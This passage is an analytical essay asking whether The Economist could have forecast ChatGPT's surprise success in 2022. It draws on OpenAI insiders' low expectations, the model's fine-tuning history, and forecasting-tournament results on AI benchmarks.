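OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to gather feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, later told the investment firm a16z that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, its next big model, and had decided to spend six months making it safer. She said that letting researchers talk to an older model would help with that work. Nick Turley, who ran the product, recalled in *Nick Turley*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast, that the team shipped ChatGPT just before the holidays, planning to come back, look at the data "and then wind it down".

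OpenAI nearly didn't launch ChatGPT. Turley said that volunteers had spent months on prototypes of more specialised tools, including one that joined meetings and one that wrote code, but testers kept wanting to use them for other things. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI shelved the chatbot that autumn to concentrate on specialised tools. OpenAI changed course in November, after those tools failed to catch on among staff and while Stable Diffusion was attracting many people to generative AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by" the chatbot.

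The decision to release ChatGPT also came too late for the edition. Roose, in a New York Times column that Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reported that OpenAI executives told staff to release a chatbot only 13 days before the launch, so around November 17th. The glossary and Standage's ten trends were already online by then, so even sources inside OpenAI could not have told Standage about the planned launch in time.

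More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, but employees who knew about the launch had expected fewer. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes an internal poll in which most people predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. According to an Atlantic account quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on the number of first-week users, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2023). OpenAI's head of sales heard that the preview wouldn't affect sales, according to TIME's *Get ready for the year ahead in AI* (2024).

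These were reasonable guesses on the evidence available. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped that summer, and in the week the edition went online Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days of ridicule. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in the year and attracted almost no interest. The Verge reported that only about 10% of the 50 or so friends and relatives who tested ChatGPT used it every day. On the night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and thought about five of the answers acceptable, according to an OpenAI podcast (2025).

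People at OpenAI continued to underestimate ChatGPT after its launch. On the podcast, Turley recalled that he wondered on the first day whether the dashboard was broken, and on the third day expected the excitement to die off. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff at their Christmas party that interest would fade, although he had several weeks of data by then.

Most of this comes from memory, and the story of a modest demo that became a worldwide success makes OpenAI look good. But the company's behaviour at the time suggests that the surprise was real. The servers crashed within hours, and Turley told The Verge that he would never have shipped an important product just before a holiday.

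Insiders may not have been the best people to judge. Roose reported that daily exposure to advanced systems had desensitised some of them, who thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. A journalist meeting the technology for the first time might therefore have had an advantage, though the Economist correspondent who tried a GPT-3 writing tool for the June briefing was not especially impressed.

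### An old model and a new one

OpenAI's staff also had reason to expect little because ChatGPT contained little new technology. They had built it by *fine-tuning* (training further) a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its main training in early 2022. According to OpenAI's launch post, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scored answers, then adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that earned high scores. It had used the same method for InstructGPT, a model it released in January 2022.

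John Schulman, a co-founder, told Heaven that ChatGPT's raw abilities were much like its predecessors' on standard tests, but that it was "more accessible and usable". His colleague Jan Leike noted that software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

The change in November 2022 was therefore mainly in adoption, although the extra training did improve the system. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's builders, said that the conversational data had a big positive effect, and Schulman thought ChatGPT was better at working out what people wanted. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* compared ChatGPT to the Netscape browser and the iPod, which made existing technologies popular.

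GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was much more capable than GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of candidates on a mock bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom tenth. Later researchers thought GPT-4's ranking was too generous, but they did not dispute that it was a large improvement.

A general newspaper had a fair chance of forecasting the shift in capability. The Economist's June briefing had given good reason to expect a better model in 2023. OpenAI had already trained one, so the main uncertainty was the release date.

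The adoption shift was much harder to foresee, because it depended on how millions of people would respond to a website. OpenAI's employees had a working product and a group of testers, and most of them still misjudged its adoption by a factor of at least 20. Three months later, Leike told Heaven that he and his colleagues still didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. An editor could reasonably have said only that some product might bring language models to a mass audience, as DALL·E had done for image generators.

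The shift in adoption also made AI the story of the year. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have reached people mainly through other companies' software, as GPT-3 did, and a correct forecast of its arrival would have interested far fewer readers.

### The 2022 tournament

Professionals with good methods did not foresee the boom either. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31st, two weeks before The Economist began to publish the edition, so they had access to nearly the same information as Standage.

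They also studied it much more closely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online with people of their own type, and later with the other type. FRI promised prizes for accuracy and rewarded written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. FRI now counts 172 questions, presumably because many of the original ones had several parts.

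By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored them in a review, which it announced in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the AI questions concerned benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved.

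| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. A forecast of 10% still allows for the event to happen, and the four errors were linked because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Someone who underestimated that improvement would get all four questions wrong. The outcome was still a large surprise, and the participants had already had a warning.

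The warning came from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor who had organised a forecasting contest in 2021. Its forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the MATH problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers improved by the contest's second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, states that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

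The participants in FRI's tournament were too optimistic about some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The participants also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. The edition's glossary also leaned towards energy and climate terms. In 2022 well-informed people may have thought clean energy a more serious subject than AI.

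Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. FRI explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Even so, the second rule's success makes the tournament a weaker excuse for The Economist, because extending the trend in its own June briefing would have led the newspaper towards AI.

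The tournament's bigger limitation as evidence about the boom is that FRI asked about benchmarks and risks, not about whether a consumer product would become popular. According to Schulman, ChatGPT barely changed the scores on standard tests, so a participant could have forecast every benchmark perfectly and still missed the boom. The results are relevant to the capability shift, and they suggest that a newspaper that predicted better models in 2023 would probably have underestimated how good they would be.

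### Eight out of eight

Good Judgment's superforecasters answered nine questions for the edition. A year later, the question on the war in Ukraine was still open, and the newspaper graded the other eight answers as correct, according to Good Judgment's *Full Marks from The Economist*. The world economy grew by 3% and China's by 5%. Ruling-party candidates won the presidential elections in Nigeria and Turkey. Vladimir Putin stayed in power, Britain did not hold a general election, China and America did not clash over Taiwan, and Russia did not detonate a nuclear device.

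This was a good result, particularly on growth, since the edition's leading article had called a global recession inevitable. But the questions suited a cautious forecaster. In six of the eight cases, the people in charge stayed in charge or nothing dramatic happened, as FRI's no-change rule would have predicted.

None of the questions was about AI, so the superforecasters could have earned a perfect score and still missed the boom. This is no criticism of their skill, since a forecaster's score covers only the questions asked, and nobody seems to have thought to ask about AI.

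Later editions do not appear to have filled the gap. Good Judgment's *What the superforecasters predict for major events in 2025* lists tariffs, elections, Chinese inflation, Ukraine "and more", which could include a question on AI. Good Judgment's *What the “superforecasters” predict for major events in 2026* mentions the American midterms, tariffs, Ukraine, the Nobel peace prize and whether two of SpaceX's Starships would transfer fuel in orbit. The Starship question shows that the format can include technology.

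A hypothetical example shows what a question about AI could have told us. Suppose that in November 2022 the editors had asked two forecasters whether a generative-AI product would pass 100m users in 2023. One says 5% and the other 20%. A common way to grade them is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. ChatGPT did pass 100m users, so the scores are:

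- for the forecast of 5%, (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025
- for the forecast of 20%, (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64

Both scores are poor, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The second forecaster did better, but this does not show that 20% was the more sensible forecast. If both made the same forecasts for 100 similar products and five succeeded, the first forecaster would do better, averaging 0.0475 to the second's 0.07. If 20 succeeded, the second would do better, averaging 0.16 to the first's 0.1825. We cannot tell from a single success which of these situations we are in.

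The editors would also have had to define a user. In early 2023 many people repeated an estimate that ChatGPT had 100m users. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought Roose's figure of 30m more reliable, because the 100m estimate relied on an outside company's guesses about web traffic. OpenAI settled the question with its own figures that November.

The edition gave no probability, so nobody can score its omission in this way. Treating the omission as a forecast of 0% would be unfair, since an editor may leave out a subject because it seems unlikely or dull, or because the newspaper already covered it in June.

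### The wrong product or the wrong subject

The surprise at OpenAI excuses The Economist for missing ChatGPT, but it is a much weaker excuse for leaving out generative AI. Employees misjudged how many people would try one product in its first weeks, but they did not doubt that the technology was important. On launch day, in posts that Willison quotes, Altman wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think". In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that the company had always known that a tipping point would come, but not when, and was surprised that ChatGPT turned out to be it. Roose reported that some executives hurried the launch because they feared that rivals would release chatbots first, which suggests that they expected people to want one.

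OpenAI's leaders had staked their careers on AI, so an editor had good reason to discount their enthusiasm. FRI is a better comparison. Its researchers made AI one of the tournament's main subjects months before ChatGPT existed, and the sceptical superforecasters had to quantify their doubts. The superforecasters were badly wrong about the benchmarks, but anyone reading their forecasts would have learned that AI was worth arguing about.

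Before the war in Ukraine, The Economist had similarly picked the right subject but missed the form it would take. Reviewing the 2022 edition, Standage wrote that it had foreseen a growing conflict between autocracy and democracy but had not expected a shooting war in Europe. If the editors had listed generative AI among the trends for 2023 but expected image generators or coding assistants to lead the way, they would have made the same kind of mistake, as would most people at OpenAI.
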